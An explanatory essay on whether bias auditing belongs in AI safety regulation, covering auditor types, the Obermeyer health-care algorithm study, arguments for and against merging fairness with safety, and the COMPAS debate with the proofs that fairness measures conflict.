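# Whether fairness and bias auditing belong within AI safety regulation

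## What a bias audit is and what AI safety regulation covers

A bias audit is a structured test, with reported results, of whether an AI system or its training data treats groups of people differently. AI safety regulation consists of laws, standards and official guidance that aim to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments disagree about whether AI safety regulation should include bias audits. Some have written checks for discrimination into their AI safety rules. Others have limited those rules to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and have left discrimination to existing civil rights, consumer and data protection law.

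Part of this disagreement is verbal, because "bias" and "safety" each have two meanings.

### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads a kilo high every morning is biased, while one that reads a kilo high some mornings and a kilo low on others is only noisy. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between bias and random error, which balances out on average. This definition doesn't involve race or sex, so a program that underrates every job applicant's experience by exactly one year is biased in the statistical sense without discriminating against anyone.

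Lawyers use "bias" to mean worse treatment, or worse results, for people with a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. US law recognises two forms. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of the characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule or system produces worse outcomes for a protected group, whatever the intention. *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, an explainer from SHRM, an association of human resources managers, illustrates the difference with a hiring test. An employer who gives the test only to certain minority applicants commits disparate treatment, while a test given to everyone has a disparate impact if it disproportionately rejects applicants from protected groups.

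The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass the test, the women's impact ratio is 0.7. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but the ratio alone doesn't decide a case. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. In older guidance on hiring algorithms, the EEOC, the US regulator for employment discrimination, described a further stage of the analysis, which considers whether the tool is a valid measure of important job-related traits.

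An AI system can be both accurate and discriminatory. A hiring model trained on ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men might predict those decisions perfectly. It would then have no statistical bias relative to its data, but it would apply the managers' preference to every new applicant. An auditor who checked only its error rate against past decisions would miss the discrimination.

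Deleting the "sex" column from the data doesn't fix this, because other columns carry the same information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) also describes a subtler failure, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects can cancel so that selection rates match, while individuals still face different rules depending on their group. Ferrara detects this by training a second model to guess a person's group purely from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first one treats the groups differently. This idea of unequal treatment is broader than the legal one. SHRM describes disparate treatment as intentional, but a model can treat groups differently through a stand-in variable without anyone intending it.

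Comparing groups can also miss discrimination against people with disabilities. Disabled applicants may do as well as others on average even if the tool screens out one person whose disability interferes with the test, and US disability law protects that person individually, as Schwartz and colleagues point out.

### What auditors examine, and who they are

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of audits of forensic DNA software, adopts a broad definition of an audit as an independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a bias audit as one that looks for discrimination based on protected attributes such as race, age, gender and religion. The target can be the training data, the model or the outcomes once people use the model.

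An auditor of training data checks who appears in it, who is missing and how the labels describe them. An auditor of a model feeds it chosen inputs and compares the outputs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes a well-known example in which outside researchers tested commercial-style facial analysis and found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. An auditor of outcomes looks at what a live system does. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes one such audit, which found that Google searches for names associated with African Americans were significantly more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records than searches for names associated with white people.

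An auditor's choice of what to examine limits what the audit can find. Inspecting a dataset, for example, cannot reveal whether developers misjudged where and how others will use their product. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which the Justice Department and other agencies issued under the Biden administration, lists such misjudgment as one of three sources of discrimination in automated systems, along with skewed or faulty data and models too opaque for anyone to check.

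Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relationship to the company they audit. Internal auditors are its employees, external auditors are independent firms it hires, and third-party auditors are people or groups it has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that other writers also call a paid contractor a "third party", so it is safer to specify whether the auditor is the developer, a hired firm, a regulator or an outside researcher.

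These auditors differ in access and credibility. The developer can see everything, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public does not regard internal audits as credible. An outside researcher is independent of the company but usually has only black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. A hired firm may see more, but the company pays it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade this kind of independence on four levels, from self-review to an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. They place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits one level below the top, because the audited company pays for them. A badly drafted standard makes matters worse by leading to what *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) calls "audit washing", in which an audit meets the letter of the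 standard and borrows its credibility without producing what the standard's creators wanted.

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, carried out its own audits of developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. The audits covered ten areas, including fairness, security and transparency. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed an applicant's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name, and the ICO judged these guesses too inaccurate even for monitoring bias. The methods the ICO lists are reading documents and interviewing staff, and do not include running the tools on test candidates. The audits therefore covered much more than a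 bias audit does, but probably examined bias in less depth.

### Narrow and broad safety

In the broad sense, AI safety means protection from any serious harm that AI causes to people, including discrimination. In the narrow sense, it means protection from severe harm by highly capable models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that many researchers say they accept something like the broad definition but use something like the narrow one in their work. One of their examples is Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which first defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

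Harding and Kirk-Giannini limit even the broad sense to work that aims to prevent or reduce harm, which leaves out much of the work on who holds power legitimately and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

The shift from broad to narrow is easiest to see in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments set up after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) had a separate section on bias under "risks from malfunctions", between reliability and loss of control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept sections on reliability and loss of control but had none on bias. They acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote and said they were focusing on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement assessments of broader concerns, including the work of a United Nations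 scientific panel. They did not argue that bias had become rarer or less important.

Frontier AI companies also mostly use the narrow sense. Many publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger extra safeguards, and in *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) finds that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chipmaker Nvidia and the model developer Cohere are exceptions that also cover discrimination. Silva also used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This result is partly due to the definitions, because each paper could have only one label and the sorting rules assigned research on discrimination to "AI ethics". Silva also found that 3 of the 254 papers with a focus on race described racial harm in the language of safety, a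 count less affected by this problem.

Audits follow the same division. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with deep access to confidential information should check the leading developers' safety and security claims. It lists four kinds of risk: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. It does not list discrimination by name. Discrimination might fit under unintended system behaviour, but the emphasis there is on large-scale harm and serious accidents. A bias auditor typically examines one system and the people it sorts, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assessing a whole company, including its hardware, internal models and decision-making.

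### One decision or many uses

The two kinds of audit also tend to deal with different technology. A program that screens job applications has one known purpose and a definite population of applicants. It produces a record of who got through, so an auditor can compute an impact ratio. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many things that its developer did not choose, and it has no selection rate. To audit one for hiring bias, an auditor has to invent a hiring task and test the model on it, and the result may not hold for a different task, or even for different instructions for the same task.

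This difficulty applies to safety in the broad sense generally. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, argues that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering an intended use, because acceptable harms differ so much between a school and a hospital. Narrow safety is somewhat easier to test for in the model itself, because a model that can help build a weapon has that ability in any product.

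It also matters who is responsible. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds the system, and the deployer uses it. A bank or an employer that builds its own tool is both. When an employer buys a screening product that runs on another company's language model, at least three organisations contribute to the decision to reject an applicant. Brundage and colleagues confine their audits to frontier developers and leave particular high-risk settings to separate, deployment-level assessments, so the employer and the vendor would both normally fall outside the safety audit.

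### Where the law can put a fairness duty

A legislature that wants AI systems checked for discrimination has several places to put the duty.

- Anti-discrimination law attaches to the decision. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, and other statutes cover credit, housing and disability. The 2024 statement from the Justice Department and its partners named nine federal agencies with relevant powers, and took the position that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to any other practice. These statutes forbid a result, and generally leave it to the employer or lender to decide whether to audit.
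- Product-safety law works before sale. The EU AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, which are those in a listed sensitive area such as hiring, credit or policing, or built into a regulated product. The scheme calls for a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market, which, as Cen and Alur explain, the provider or an outside body carries out depending on the case.
- Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The US Federal Trade Commission used it to ban a company from surveillance with facial recognition after an improper deployment. Data protection law can do similar work, and the ICO relied on it for its recruitment audits.
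- Government purchasing rules let a public body demand a bias audit as a condition of the contract. *Outsider Oversight* mentions legislative proposals of this kind for facial recognition. Such rules bind only the vendors who want the government's business.
- Laws on the most capable models put duties on a few large developers. Examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the EU AI Act on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that arises from the most capable general-purpose models.

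The question in the following cases is whether fairness duties should share a statute, a regulator and an audit with safety duties. A government can combine some of these and separate others. For example, the UK's 2023 policy paper on AI listed "safety, security and robustness" and fairness as separate principles in one framework, while the ICO examined fairness in recruitment tools under data protection law. A shared audit is at least conceivable, since Brundage and colleagues remark that a reader could accept their overall scheme but prefer a different set of risks.

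Two legislators who both consider algorithmic discrimination among the worst things AI does today could still disagree about where to regulate it. One might want a civil rights agency to handle it, because that agency knows the case law and can act against the employer who made the decision. The other might want it in the safety statute, because that statute requires developers to submit to inspection before anyone gets hurt.

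## Arguments for and against treating fairness as a safety matter

Much of the argument about whether fairness belongs in AI safety takes place between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety.

### The two communities

AI ethics grew out of studies of discrimination by systems already in use, such as face analysis and search engines. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than any person could wipe out humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers object that safety research draws money and talent towards unlikely catastrophes and away from people whom AI is harming now. The complaint about ethics research is that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" doesn't tell an engineer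 what to change in a model.

Some of this debate is hostile. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that people who work on AI bias want to broaden every term for anti-extinction work because they want to kill that work. Silva repeats a charge by the critics Gebru and Torres that much of the safety movement's thinking descends from eugenics. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classified papers from both fields and found that 95.4% did not engage with the dispute. Of the other 163 papers, 72 treated the two fields as separate projects that can coexist, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 were openly confrontational.

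Safety and ethics researchers also don't work together much. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. Chains of five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The separation is real but moderate, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

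*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human participants. The study recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so its sample may understate the divide between them.

By Silva's count, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers at the main conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, just ahead of ethics at 6.0%. Only 0.4% of safety papers used an audit as evidence, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers. A regulator who wanted one team to audit for both kinds of harm would therefore have to recruit from two groups that use different methods and share few projects.

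Some writers think the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is a mistake. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) attributes it mostly to misunderstandings and suggests both sides would do better to unite against people who want to accelerate AI development. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety community, points out that both camps want mandatory evaluations and standards, and that their infighting helps companies that want neither.

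### The health-care algorithm study

One study is useful for testing nearly all the arguments. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

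*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found little bias.

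Obermeyer and colleagues also checked the scores against health and got a very different result. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a tool that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

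To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change in a separate experiment and found a smaller effect. Among the new models they trained on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for one that predicted total cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

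The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

### For inclusion: discrimination is already a serious harm

If safety rules exist to prevent serious harm, and AI systems are already causing serious harm by discriminating, then safety rules should cover discrimination. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) supports this with an analogy to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. The car industry had treated safety as a matter of better drivers and roads, leaving out car design, the one thing manufacturers controlled. Nader argued for judging cars by what happened to the people in and around them. On this view, AI developers make a similar mistake when they leave out the harms their systems do to marginalised people in ordinary use. Silva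 goes further and argues that the difference between "catastrophe" and "bias" is who is harmed, not how severe the harm is.

The health-care study shows that discrimination can put lives at risk. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients' worse blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and their worse diabetes implied a 30% difference. But these figures measure how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many died because the software passed them over.

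Opponents can accept all of this and still object, because the severity of a harm doesn't settle which law should apply. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* favours the broad sense of safety, but admits that the boundary is hard to draw and asks whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. A country can regulate exhaust fumes strictly without assigning the job to its car safety regulator. To answer this objection, auditors would have to find discrimination, for example in hiring tools or image datasets, that other laws miss and that a safety rule would catch.

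### For inclusion: both audits need the same access

Bias auditors and safety auditors both need documents, access to the model, and independence from the company. Securing these from developers is slow and politically difficult, so doing it separately for each kind of audit would waste effort.

Roytburg and Miller make a version of this case, calling for shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly. They also suggest that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help bias auditors. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how much their access to a system's training data and objective mattered. Researchers without that access can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause.

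However, the decisive evidence in the health-care study was the patients' medical records, which came from the hospital and could not have been obtained by inspecting the developer. Many bias audits depend on data about applicants, borrowers or patients, which the deployer holds and a frontier safety auditor would have no reason to request. Bias and safety audits both need access to documents and independent auditors, but they overlap much less in the data they need. The argument from this overlap would be stronger if audits of language models and hiring tools kept failing because auditors lacked something that a safety law already requires developers to hand over.

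### For inclusion: a "safe" system could still be unfair

Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in Policy Circle's *AI safety* that standards covering only obvious harm will approve some exploitative or unfair systems. Companies will then advertise those systems as safe, and the label will protect them from criticism. Deepak P imagines a ride-hailing app that delivers every passenger safely but penalises a driver for low ratings that aren't the driver's fault. The health-care software would probably have passed a narrow safety test too, since it could not build a weapon or attack a network.

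Safety measures can themselves cause unfairness. Silva found several papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, which developers use to make models less harmful, work worse for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers all presented this as an ethical problem. A regulator who required such filters without checking whom they affected could make discrimination worse.

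A simpler remedy for misleading labels is to use accurate ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, told Albergotti that people should be more precise about their concerns. People don't take a building's fire certificate as proof that the landlord rents to everyone equally. The UK government has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which makes that confusion less likely. But a better name doesn't stop filters from discriminating, so that part of the argument still stands. The rest depends on whether companies or regulators use a safety approval to deflect complaints about discrimination.

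### Against inclusion: it spreads scarce expertise too thin

Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the skills they need have little to do with employment statistics. Yudkowsky says that preventing extinction and making banks' lending fair are different projects and need different names. Albergotti compares the broad definition of AI safety to putting the US workplace safety agency in charge of discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. In the United States, a separate agency, the EEOC, handles workplace discrimination.

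Expert opinion gives this argument some support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Discrimination was not among the five risks they expected to be most severe over the next five years. Those were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

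But that list doesn't match the narrow definition of safety either, because concentration of power and false information are largely social problems. The experts also thought that each of the 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic precautions. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights and institutions.

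It is also unclear how much expertise there is to dilute. Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, or controlling untrustworthy models. The count leaves out companies' unpublished work, which includes much of the testing for dangerous capabilities. An agency can also employ separate teams for fairness and severe risks. The European Union and China have both put fairness duties and severe risks into the same rules, so if the dilution argument is right, their regulators should be worse at testing for severe risks than they would be under separate rules.

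### Against inclusion: fairness has no agreed standard

A safety rule needs a standard that inspectors can enforce, but people disagree about what counts as fair treatment in a way that they don't disagree about whether a model should help start a pandemic. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that even health care has no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed models will produce biased results. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was fair by one reasonable measure and badly unfair by another.

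The comparison somewhat overstates how settled safety testing is. People agree about which severe harms to avoid, but not about which test score shows that a model is too dangerous to release. Several technical researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single number. A law can also work without a pass mark, by requiring companies to measure outcomes in a specified way and publish the results. Disagreement about fairness is therefore a strong objection to banning systems that score below a threshold, but a weaker one to requiring disclosure. The main question is whether people who disagree about a risk score or a hiring tool can at least agree on which measure suits that decision.

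### Against inclusion: discrimination law is enough

The law already prohibits employers and lenders from discriminating, whether or not they use software to make decisions. Agencies and courts have decades of experience with these rules. A second set of duties in a safety statute would add cost and uncertainty, and might contradict the existing rules.

Herbosch takes a moderate position in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. He compares the EU AI Act with a proposed US moratorium on state AI laws and concludes that both fall short of their own aims. He would rely on established areas of law, including non-discrimination law, and add a few narrow procedural duties such as good documentation.

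Herbosch's additions suggest a weakness in the stronger version. Discrimination law usually depends on someone noticing the discrimination and complaining. A patient whom the health-care software passed over would not have seen their own score or anyone else's, and would have had no reason to suspect race, which the software did not use. Finding the bias took the records of nearly 50,000 people. Without some duty to test or keep records, a right to equal treatment can be very hard to use. Lending and hiring are good places to check whether older statutes fill this gap, because US regulators have long experience with discrimination in both. Colorado, which passed a law on algorithmic discrimination and later repealed it, offers another test.

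### Against inclusion: it puts safety rules at political risk

Rules against severe harm need support from across the political spectrum to pass and to survive a change of government. Race and gender divide voters along party lines, so attaching fairness to safety gives one party a reason to oppose the whole package.

Albergotti reports that someone who attended a 2024 meeting of a committee that advises the White House on AI feared "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Albergotti adds that advocates worry that incidents such as Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as Black hurt the AI safety movement as a whole.

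Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, replied that the broad definition was the original one and that the UK had tried to narrow it. She added that there is some support in both parties for addressing many of the issues the broad definition covers, including fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that if the narrow definition leads people to equate safety with existential risk, those who doubt the risk will resist safety measures in general.

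Dropping fairness from safety bills may not soften opposition to them. Transformer describes heavy lobbying by technology companies against strict safety rules for advanced AI, and those companies would presumably keep lobbying if the bills left fairness out. Evidence for the political argument would have to show that narrow laws succeed where broader ones fail, and that the broader ones fail because of their fairness provisions rather than because companies dislike their cost.

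### The criticism from the other side

Some people who care deeply about injustice don't want to call it a safety problem. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, argues that governments treat safety as a job for administrators, who respond with audits, standards and reports. Chen is concerned about harms from constant surveillance and workers' loss of power, which make AI profitable. Auditors can't do much about either, so the safety label leaves reformers arguing over how well a system is run when they wanted to ask whether it should exist.

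Chen takes a parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising freedom from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, that promise made state violence look legitimate so long as officials followed procedure, and reform became a project of modernising the police.

Ragnedda and Ruiu call a related worry "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks the prediction, and the institution then presents the choice to the public with the auditor's approval. They would require auditors to ask who set the system's goal, who controls it, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can challenge a decision. In the health-care case, asking the first question would have exposed the problem. But even the improved software did not address the reasons Black patients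 received less care.

Audits do have these limits, but that is a poor reason to go without them. Sicker patients would have gained places in the programme, and a technical study revealed how badly the institution had chosen its goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves want to add their questions to existing assessments, and Chen agrees that AI should be safe. Chen's warning will look right if employers and developers pay for their audits, publish the numbers and keep making the same decisions.

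## The COMPAS risk score and fairness measures that conflict

In 2016 a news organisation and a software company analysed COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and disagreed about whether it was racially biased. They mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which ones measured fairness. Researchers soon proved that a score can rarely do well on both sides' measures at once.

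### What ProPublica and Northpointe found

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, based its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the company kept the exact calculation secret. The journalists could therefore only compare the scores with what defendants went on to do.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists used a public records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 defendants.

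COMPAS flagged as higher risk 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (44.9%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23.5%). It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating 47.7% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended, so a judge could interpret the label similarly for both groups. The company called the gap in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

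ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees a high-risk label wants to know how often that label is right, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting it anyway.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's journalists had built their two-year dataset incorrectly, which raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its case.

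In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using COMPAS in sentencing, in a case brought by a defendant named Loomis. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the trial judge had cited Loomis's high score when sentencing him to eleven years.

### Four measures of fairness

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the main fairness measures in a common notation, simplified slightly here. Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, F = 1 means that the tool flags them, S is their score, and a and b are the two groups. For example, P(F = 1 | Y = 0, a) is the share of non-reoffenders in group a whom the tool flags.

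- Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group: P(F = 1 | a) = P(F = 1 | b). COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The impact ratio is a way of measuring departures from demographic parity.
- Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, requires two things. The false positive rate must match, so P(F = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, b), and so must the false negative rate, so P(F = 0 | Y = 1, a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, b). COMPAS failed on both.
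- Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, b). COMPAS came close, at 63% and 59%.
- Calibration requires every score to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) for each score s. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated.

Chouldechova considered demographic parity well suited to hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, so she set it aside. The COMPAS dispute was therefore mainly over whether to judge the score by equal error rates, as ProPublica did, or by predictive parity, as Northpointe did.

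### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that a single equation connects the error rates to predictive parity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

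The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for every correct flag, so multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

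| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool misses (40%) | 200 | 120 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags (60% of them reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The designer could equalise the error rates by flagging another 160 non-reoffenders in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 40%. But this would help nobody in group A, and only 39% of the flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A.

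If the positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same for both groups, the false positive rate varies only with p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so groups with different base rates have different false positive rates. A tool that never flagged anyone wrongly would avoid this, because its false positive rate would be zero in both groups even if it missed some reoffenders, but COMPAS flagged many people wrongly.

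In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR for white defendants had matched those for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27% by the equation, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Northpointe was therefore right that most of the gap came from the difference in base rates, but that doesn't show that the gap is acceptable.

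Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They required strict calibration, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

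Suppose reoffenders have the same average score, x, in groups A and B, and non-reoffenders have the same average score, y, in both. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score identifies every reoffender with certainty. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result also applies to human decision-makers, so a court can't avoid the conflict by returning to judges' intuition.

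Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration. For example, if group A has a higher reoffending rate, a tool with equal error rates will flag a larger share of group A, unless it flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often and so predicts nothing.

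Smola and Smola also prove that passing a finite list of fairness tests never guarantees fairness, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further test will detect a difference. Their definition of a test includes comparisons nobody would care about, so this result is less alarming than it sounds.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorems rule out satisfying every fairness measure perfectly, but a regulator might accept small gaps. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much total unfairness must remain. For scores that are correct on average across the whole population, a weighted sum of the calibration gap and the gaps in average scores equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how much reoffending rates differ between groups. A more accurate score therefore has less total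 unfairness.

Elzayn and Goldin tested standard methods for reducing bias on the COMPAS data and found that improving one measure tended to worsen another. The methods also tended to increase the total, because they made predictions less accurate. The total is a net figure, so it can be small even when individual gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

The base rates are also a problem, because reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating the danger that Black defendants pose. The health-care software in the previous section had a similar fault,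 because it predicted spending accurately and illness badly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness constraints needn't make COMPAS worse at predicting actual crime, but this is hard to check without reliable data on actual crime.

### Choosing a measure is a choice about values

Both sides have good moral arguments for their measures. If a score is miscalibrated, two people with the same score pose different risks depending on their group, and a judge who knows this has a reason to treat them differently because of race. If error rates differ between groups, people who behave identically face different chances of punishment.

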